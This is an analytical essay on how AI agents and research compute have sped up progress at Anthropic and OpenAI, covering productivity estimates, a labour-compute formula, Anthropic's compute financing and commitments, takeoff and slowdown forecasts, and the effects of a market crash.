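In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

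The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In that assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

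### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output, because a model's ability depends on training compute as well as on methods. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

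Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so if compute is fixed, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models.

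More careful measurements give lower figures or cover only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) used the same figure in several economic models and found that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good as the old.

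METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

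Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was sceptical of an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interprets such a claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic values its AI as much as it would value having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely at the time.

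If research compute grew along with labour, the researchers would not need such an enormous gain. Tripling both would also make methods improve three times as fast.

### Tadepalli's formula

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the idea that researchers and compute are each useful only as far as the other allows. Researchers without chips can't find out which ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

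**speed of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose AI doubles the work that researchers get done. With the same compute, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. An additional chip also adds 46% more to progress than before, so a developer that had bought chips until the next one was just worth its price now has a reason to buy more.

Each purchase makes the next chip less useful. Under this formula, the value of another chip falls back to its price when research compute has doubled too. Progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, a developer whose researchers become K times as productive should therefore have K times the research compute.

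On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, this attributes 44% to AI itself and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute. Barlark also relays comments from Anthropic's staff that fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said the work was no longer limited by code but by ideas and compute.

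METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made it worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. METR could reasonably credit AI with both, and Tadepalli considers this a possible reading of METR's estimate. But a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute needs to know how fast progress would be if AI kept improving but Anthropic did not get the extra compute. In the example, progress would be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, however one assigns the credit.

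### The price of extra compute

Tadepalli accepts that the price of compute probably changes. A developer can get more research compute by buying chips, which may be scarce, or by diverting chips it already uses to serve customers and train models, starting with the least valuable uses. As it diverts more chips, it has to give up more valuable work.

The table shows results for the example of doubled labour when the price of an additional unit rises by a fixed percentage each time the developer doubles its research compute. The last column applies AI's share of the gain to METR's 80%.

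| Price rise per doubling | Research compute | Speed of progress | AI's share of the gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00× | 2.00× | 55% | 44% |
| 20% | 1.60× | 1.81× | 64% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.40× | 1.70× | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 1.23× | 1.60× | 81% | 64% |
| No extra compute at any price | 1.00× | 1.46× | 100% | 80% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's result that AI accounts for 80% of the joint gain only if the price rises about 2.5-fold per doubling, which agrees with the fourth row. Such a steep rise seems unlikely, but the claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half fails once the price rises by more than about 15% per doubling. Anthropic was rationing customers' access in early 2026, so moving chips to research would have cost it sales, and compute could easily have become 15% more expensive to divert.

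Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading developers pay close attention to how they use their chips. Developers can move existing chips between jobs quickly, but building new data centres takes years, so a developer could want far more research compute than it could get.

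### How far researchers can replace chips

Under the formula, a hundred times the labour would make progress 12.6 times as fast, even with compute fixed. That would be impossible if every idea needed a test of a fixed size, because the chips could run only as many tests as before. Whether extra labour can make up for fixed compute is central to whether AI could cause an explosion in its own abilities through better software alone. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes some experts who expect a feedback loop and others who think compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new methods, would stop it.

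If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, the case for compute is stronger. Barlark reports that AI's share of the joint gain would then stay below 75% even if the price of compute rose fourfold per doubling.

The exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, are also assumptions. In such a formula, a company that spends its money well divides it in proportion to the exponents. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55. If a company spent twice as much on research compute as on staff, labour's exponent would be 0.33, and AI would account for a third of the joint gain at a constant price. Tadepalli's estimate is therefore more convincing as evidence that compute mattered a lot than as a measurement of AI's share.

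### Did Anthropic expand its research compute?

Published data do not establish whether Anthropic did what the argument implies it should have done. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so its research compute has almost certainly grown too. But compute was already growing rapidly when progress was slower, so research compute can explain the acceleration only if it has risen above that earlier trend.

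If a company had planned to use 40% of its compute for research, then to double that amount it would have to either raise research's share to 80% or get 40% more compute than planned and use all of the addition for research. Anyone with records of Anthropic's compute use over the past two years could check whether something like this happened.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research and development compute, and safety work about 6%. These shares for a single month don't show whether research compute was growing, or how it compared with the compute used to serve customers. The 12% understates AI's role if, as METR's interviews suggest, agents help with much of the research that people direct.

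METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. An independent check would have been useful because the two are hard to separate. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measures.

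METR's finding counts against forecasts that tie progress closely to training compute, such as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025). Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so the speedup must have come from either AI labour or research compute.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' use of agents than about the overall pace of its research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

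If agents could do 46% of a researcher's whole job without supervision, the researcher would get through the rest 1.85 times as fast. With research compute fixed, that would make progress 1.4 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula. The true effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger, because agents can try things that people would never have had time for.

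The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the list-price value of researchers' use had been doubling about once a month. At that pace the median would reach almost $10 million a day within a year, so growth has to slow soon. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a chip that is running an agent can't be used for an experiment or a customer.

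Heavy use of agents also doesn't prove that research has sped up in proportion. By September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time, whether or not the agents discover anything. OpenAI's September report says that researchers are running more experiments, but that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as these measures.

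### Better choices of experiment

AI could reduce the need for research compute by choosing experiments well. If its choices let researchers learn twice as much from the same amount of compute, a developer that only wanted to maintain its current pace would need half as much research compute.

In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the usefulness of compute makes progress 1.37 times as fast with the same chips. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the doubling also makes it worthwhile for a developer to use about 76% more chips for research.

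The result changes if ideas are scarce and each one needs a fixed amount of useful testing. Better experiments would then free chips that the developer could use to serve customers. This is possible, because Anthropic's staff say that ideas are one of the two things holding them back. But agents also produce ideas, and competition gives developers a reason to use the freed chips for more research. Better experimental judgement is therefore more likely to raise the value of research compute than to reduce demand for it, at least while developers still have promising ideas to test.

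### Moving compute from research to customers

Larsen and Dean would slow progress by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, rather than the size of its training runs. In one of their examples, a company without limits uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% solely to serve customers. With limits, it uses 20% to improve capabilities and 51% to serve customers. The company could keep earning money from its chips, so slowing down this way would cost it less than leaving them idle.

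Companies would measure the split in four steps:

1. They log every job, with its chip type, running time, user and, depending on the job, its code, data or model.
2. They convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much compute was idle, and use AI and human reviewers to classify each job.
3. They publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects classified as having little effect on capabilities. Software picks these projects at random, giving those that use more compute a higher chance.
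4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

Any work that improves capabilities counts towards the limit, even if it also improves safety. The agents that help with that work also count, as do customer conversations that the company later uses for training. Without this rule, a company could run research agents as ordinary inference and report that it was serving users.

Larsen and Dean say the basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. A company could run research on outside computers that the log doesn't cover, or classify capabilities work as something else. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without telling them. Some customers also have agreements that prevent the company from keeping transcripts, which leaves an auditor less to inspect.

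With additional measures, Larsen and Dean think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%, or 30% more than it admitted. They want false reports to carry legal liability, which would give chief executives a reason to check their own companies' figures.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% of the total would slow progress in methods by 42% if researchers stayed as productive as before. Their productivity would probably fall, because the limit also covers their agents. If losing many of those agents halved the researchers' output, progress would slow by 60%.

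The effect would weaken as companies added chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 20% of it would equal the old research budget after about 16 months. To keep research compute from growing beyond that, regulators would have to lower the permitted share repeatedly or limit the absolute amount.

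## Anthropic's compute spending and the commitments behind it

A developer's compute can grow only as fast as its funding allows. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. By November 2026, Anthropic had also signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, that run until 2045.

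### A bill that outran the plan

Until the middle of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its compute bill. The table takes its 2025 figures from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), its second-quarter 2026 figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and its third-quarter revenue from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures follow from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which puts compute at 55% of revenue for the first half of the year.

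| Period | Compute cost | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.3bn | $4.6bn | $0.60 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $3.4bn | $4.7bn | $1.40 |
| Apr–June 2026 | $5.6bn | $11.6bn | $2.10 |
| July–Sept 2026 | nearly $10bn | $17.0bn | $1.70 |

Anthropic had reserved much of its capacity in advance, so its compute bill did not at first rise with each new customer. In the third quarter it needed more than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. If short-term capacity was only 13% more expensive, the premium would equal the entire loss, though a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

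Anthropic had planned cautiously. In December 2025, Amodei said that developers have to arrange capacity years before they know what it will earn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile, with growth so slow that it expected to do better nine times out of ten. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running models, according to Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026). If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion it had committed, Anthropic was planning to spend about $15 billion. By the end of September, Anthropic had spent about $19 billion.

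A developer that reserves too little compute has to pay more for it later or turn customers away, which gives it a reason to reserve more next time. Rivals also exploit the shortage. OpenAI told investors in April that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If both companies' spending kept growing at recent rates, Anthropic's would overtake OpenAI's around the end of 2027.

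### Who owns the chips and who borrows

Anthropic rents nearly all of this compute. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully, while compute cost it about $9 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own the chips in their own data centres and rent them out. For more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, investors instead lend to a company that exists only to own the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how the money moves:

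1. Investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, agree to lend $34.5 billion to the new company, AI XPV Platform.
2. AI XPV Platform draws the money in about 16 stages and buys racks of TPUs as they arrive.
3. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years.
4. It uses Anthropic's payments to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then makes up what the senior lenders have still not got back, up to about $29 billion.

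The lenders fall into three groups, depending on who gets repaid first:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6.0bn | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2, senior | $24.0bn | 5.75% | yes |
| B, junior | $4.5bn | 8.5% | no |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when AI XPV Platform still owed $20 billion to the senior lenders and $4.5 billion to the junior (B) lenders, and the racks sold for $8 billion. The senior lenders would get the $8 billion plus $12 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would get nothing, which is why they charge more. If the senior A2 lenders had also charged 8.5%, interest would cost up to $660 million more a year. Broadcom's support saves at most that amount, because the A2 lenders also accept a lower rate for being repaid before the B lenders.

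Developers have separately borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a company that runs AI data centres, will rent them and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the five, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips. Whoever is paying for the powered space when the first chips are out of date will therefore have a strong reason to fill it with new ones.

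Altogether, investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit leading developers' compute growth in the near term. Broadcom and Google back the loans because they profit when more TPUs go into service. Their support makes it cheaper for Anthropic to expand, but exposes these chip sellers to losses if Anthropic fails.

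Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that pay for chip rent. Anthropic doesn't pay the 9% interest in cash, so the interest is added to the debt. If the full amount stayed outstanding for five years, Anthropic would owe about $65 billion.

### What Anthropic owes if demand falls

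Anthropic can leave some of its contracts much more easily than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum commitments to the three cloud companies, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes the SpaceX contract.

| Supplier | Commitment | Length | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | 7 to 10 years | pays the difference |
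| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | 7 to 10 years | owes the minimum anyway |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | 7 to 10 years | owes the minimum anyway |
| AI XPV Platform | lease on $34.5bn of racks | 5 years | owes the rent anyway |
| SpaceX | $1.25bn a month | to May 2029 | can leave with 90 days' notice |

Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, it owes nothing for it until then. Dina, relaying Reuters' report on a draft prospectus, says Anthropic has $518 billion in commitments and either cannot cancel about 80% of them or must pay regardless of how much it uses. Tully, counting a later and longer list of contracts, puts the share at 70% of $630 billion. Both shares come to a little over $400 billion.

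Of the full $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Another $381 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Most of the remaining $449 billion or so is due between 2031 and 2045.

If Anthropic's revenue fell by a third, to $45 billion a year, and stayed there, the company would be about $25 billion short in the first year, before paying any staff. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could easily cover the first year, but the gap would then grow to about $70 billion a year. The money would run out about three and a half years after revenue fell,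 or sooner once salaries and other costs were included. Anthropic therefore has time to respond to a fall in demand, but it couldn't close the gap just by cutting back.

### Do the commitments force faster progress?

According to one argument, this spending speeds up AI development through a feedback loop in which commitments require more revenue, more revenue requires better models, and better models justify buying more compute.

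There is good evidence that Anthropic needs revenue to meet its commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future service, around 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

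Whether Anthropic needs better models to increase its revenue depends on how supply compares with demand. During the shortage of 2026, demand for tokens was growing about three times as fast as chips' capacity to produce them, so Anthropic could sell more of its existing models just by getting more chips. Its established customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase probably came from better models that could do more of the customers' work, but the figure doesn't show how much. If supply caught up with demand, customers could choose freely between developers, and Anthropic would lose revenue much sooner if its model were weaker.

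The timing of some deals fits the last link, in which better models lead to new purchases. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and in the next two months it signed large contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. But it had already announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025. Anthropic therefore made some purchases in expectation of results, and that expectation would have led it to buy chips even without earlier commitments.

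Anthropic's commitments average $117 billion a year, about three times its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach that level in about nine months. The signed contracts secure much slower growth than this, so the trend will continue only if Anthropic chooses to sign many more.

### What an idle site costs

Colossus 2 had cost about $35 billion by June 2026, roughly the same as Anthropic's TPU deal. If an owner writes off $35 billion evenly over five years, the loss in value is:

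**$35 billion / (5 × 365 days) ≈ $19 million a day**

Six idle weeks would use up about $800 million of that value. This figure is somewhat too high for a whole site, because the buildings and power equipment last longer than the chips. If 80% of the cost is for equipment that lasts five years and the rest is for equipment that lasts twenty, the loss is about $16 million a day. The chips may also keep their value for longer in a shortage. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

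A rational owner should ignore the $19 million when deciding whether to run the site, because the value falls whether or not the site runs. The owner can still avoid other costs, mainly electricity and upkeep. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site that draws 1.1 gigawatts uses about $2 million of electricity a day. Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt implies that Colossus 2 could have earned $26 million to $31 million a day at its June size, more than ten times what switching it off would save in electricity.

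The same reasoning applies to rented chips. Once Anthropic has to pay Google whether or not it uses the chips, using them for another hour costs it almost nothing extra. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep the chips busy, but not necessarily with training. Slowing down is expensive only when a developer has no other profitable use for its chips.

Debt can still distort the decision when a company is close to failing. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion, and a steady course would earn it $90 billion for certain. Its lenders would get all $90 billion and its shareholders nothing. A hurried attempt at a much better model would have a 40% chance of earning $150 billion and would otherwise earn $20 billion. That averages $72 billion, less than the steady course, but the shareholders would favor the attempt because they would keep $50 billion if it succeeded and lose nothing if it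 failed. With about $200 billion in cash, Anthropic was far from this position in late 2026. Heavy fixed commitments could quickly put a developer in this position if its revenue collapsed, and the pressure to take risks with a new model would be greatest then.

### Investment in Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson built a loop between results and investment into a formal model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power:

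**effective compute = spending on training × FLOP per dollar × quality of methods**

In Davidson's model, investment at first grows at roughly its existing rate. Then there is a "wake-up", when impressive AI systems convince investors and governments that the technology matters a great deal. After that, investment grows much faster, at a rate Davidson based on wartime munitions spending and the chip industry's fastest periods of growth. AI also does a growing share of the research that improves chips and methods. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it.

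A small change in how fast investment grows has a large effect on training compute over a few years. Suppose FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, and spending grows 1.5-fold a year before the wake-up and threefold after it. Training compute would then grow 2.1-fold a year before the wake-up and 4.2-fold a year after it. Over five years, it would grow 41-fold at the slower rate and about 1,300-fold at the faster one.

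Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, but investors moved far sooner. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. This supports his idea that impressive results attract money, although the change was more gradual than a single date implies. His model is less helpful for judging pressure from commitments. In the model, investment rises because people expect more from AI. It doesn't include five-year leases, minimum payments, or a crash in which investors reverse course.

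### How long can spending keep growing?

Anthropic and OpenAI could grow so fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30% of the operating total. Even with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the five probably had less than half of that total.

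The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute quadrupled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

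To keep quadrupling their compute after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips improve. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to dramatically speed up the whole economy.

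The largest cloud companies are already close to the most they can fund from their own earnings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion and reports that even this doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Their spending has been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI says it now takes most of their operating profits. If it takes 80%, and profits grow 25% a year, spending will exceed profits within a year. It will overtake operating cash flow somewhat later, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. The companies will then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same pace.

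The Information has argued that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck, while Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's loans suggests the opposite. Both views are plausible given the scale of the financing planned next. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips and data centres by the end of 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the total would be about $1 trillion. The $34.5 billion TPU loan shows that investors are willing to finance the first few percent of that.

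### Nesov's forecast of a slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post from 2025, Nesov calculated what happens to training compute when spending stops rising. The clusters that developers used to train their largest models had been on course to become about 160 times as powerful between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Most of that growth came from spending, since a dollar bought only about 1.4 times as much compute each year. To sustain the pace, the cost of the largest cluster had to rise about 2.35-fold a year:

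| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4bn to $5bn |
| 2026 | $22bn to $28bn |
| 2028 | $140bn |
| 2030 | $770bn |

Nesov considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion very unlikely unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase that took the six years from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

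Leasing makes the forecast for 2028 easier to meet than it seemed. Spread over five years, a $140 billion system costs $28 billion a year plus interest, which a company with Anthropic's revenue in late 2026 might afford. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, more than twice that revenue. Nesov's forecast also applied only if AI fell short of enormous commercial success. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $68 billion in about nine months, and that OpenAI's roughly tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Growth like that could delay the slowdown by a few years, but it would have to continue at a size no company has reached.

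Some commenters on Nesov's post predict a milder slowdown. One, reasoning from the supply of chips instead of money, calculates that compute would still grow 1.56-fold a year if, each year, factories raised output 1.3-fold and each unit of chip area became 1.2 times as powerful. Another expects Nvidia to lose most of its profit margin, which would make data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this saving would come only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The second commenter also expects that if compute growth falls sharply by 2029, progress won't visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers take years to learn how to use the chips they already have.

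### What a crash would change

Investors became much more nervous about AI in late 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip companies' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the worst day, 5 November, to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political obstacles to building data centres.

Anthropic could still raise money in that market. Its shares began trading on 19 November, when US indexes were at seven-month lows, and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This implies an offer price of about $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78 given two days earlier in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors were selling AI shares in general but paid more than expected for Anthropic's, so the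 fall in prices had not yet cut off funding for the leading developers.

A deeper crash would affect new construction first. Lenders would want higher interest or refuse to lend, and guarantees from chip makers such as Broadcom would be worth less because their own businesses would suffer at the same time as Anthropic's. Projects that already have their loans would mostly continue.

The stock of AI chips would keep growing unless chip production almost stopped. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, so chips less than a year old provide about 62% of the world's AI computing power. The table shows how much the stock would grow in the following year if no chips were retired.

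| Chips added in the following year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|
| Enough to continue the trend | 2.6× |
| Same spending, with 49% more compute per dollar | 1.9× |
| Same computing power as the year before | 1.6× |
| Half as much | 1.3× |
| A tenth as much | 1.06× |

The price of using existing chips could fall much further. The owner of a site like Colossus 2 would keep running it as long as the income covered electricity and upkeep, so rents could drop by roughly 90% before it made sense to shut the site down. Owners with large debts might go bankrupt, but their lenders would want to keep the chips running for the same reason.

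Cheap compute would help developers with cash and short contracts. Anthropic could give SpaceX 90 days' notice and look for a lower price, but it would still owe Google and Amazon what it had promised. If customers also used less, solvent developers would have spare chips for research. Under the formula Tadepalli used, doubling research compute makes progress 37% faster. A crash could therefore speed up progress for a year or two before the lack of new chips began to slow it.

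Even if Anthropic defaulted, its chips would probably stay in use. Broadcom could take over the lease on the TPUs and find another tenant, and the most likely tenants for a gigawatt of AI chips are Anthropic's competitors.
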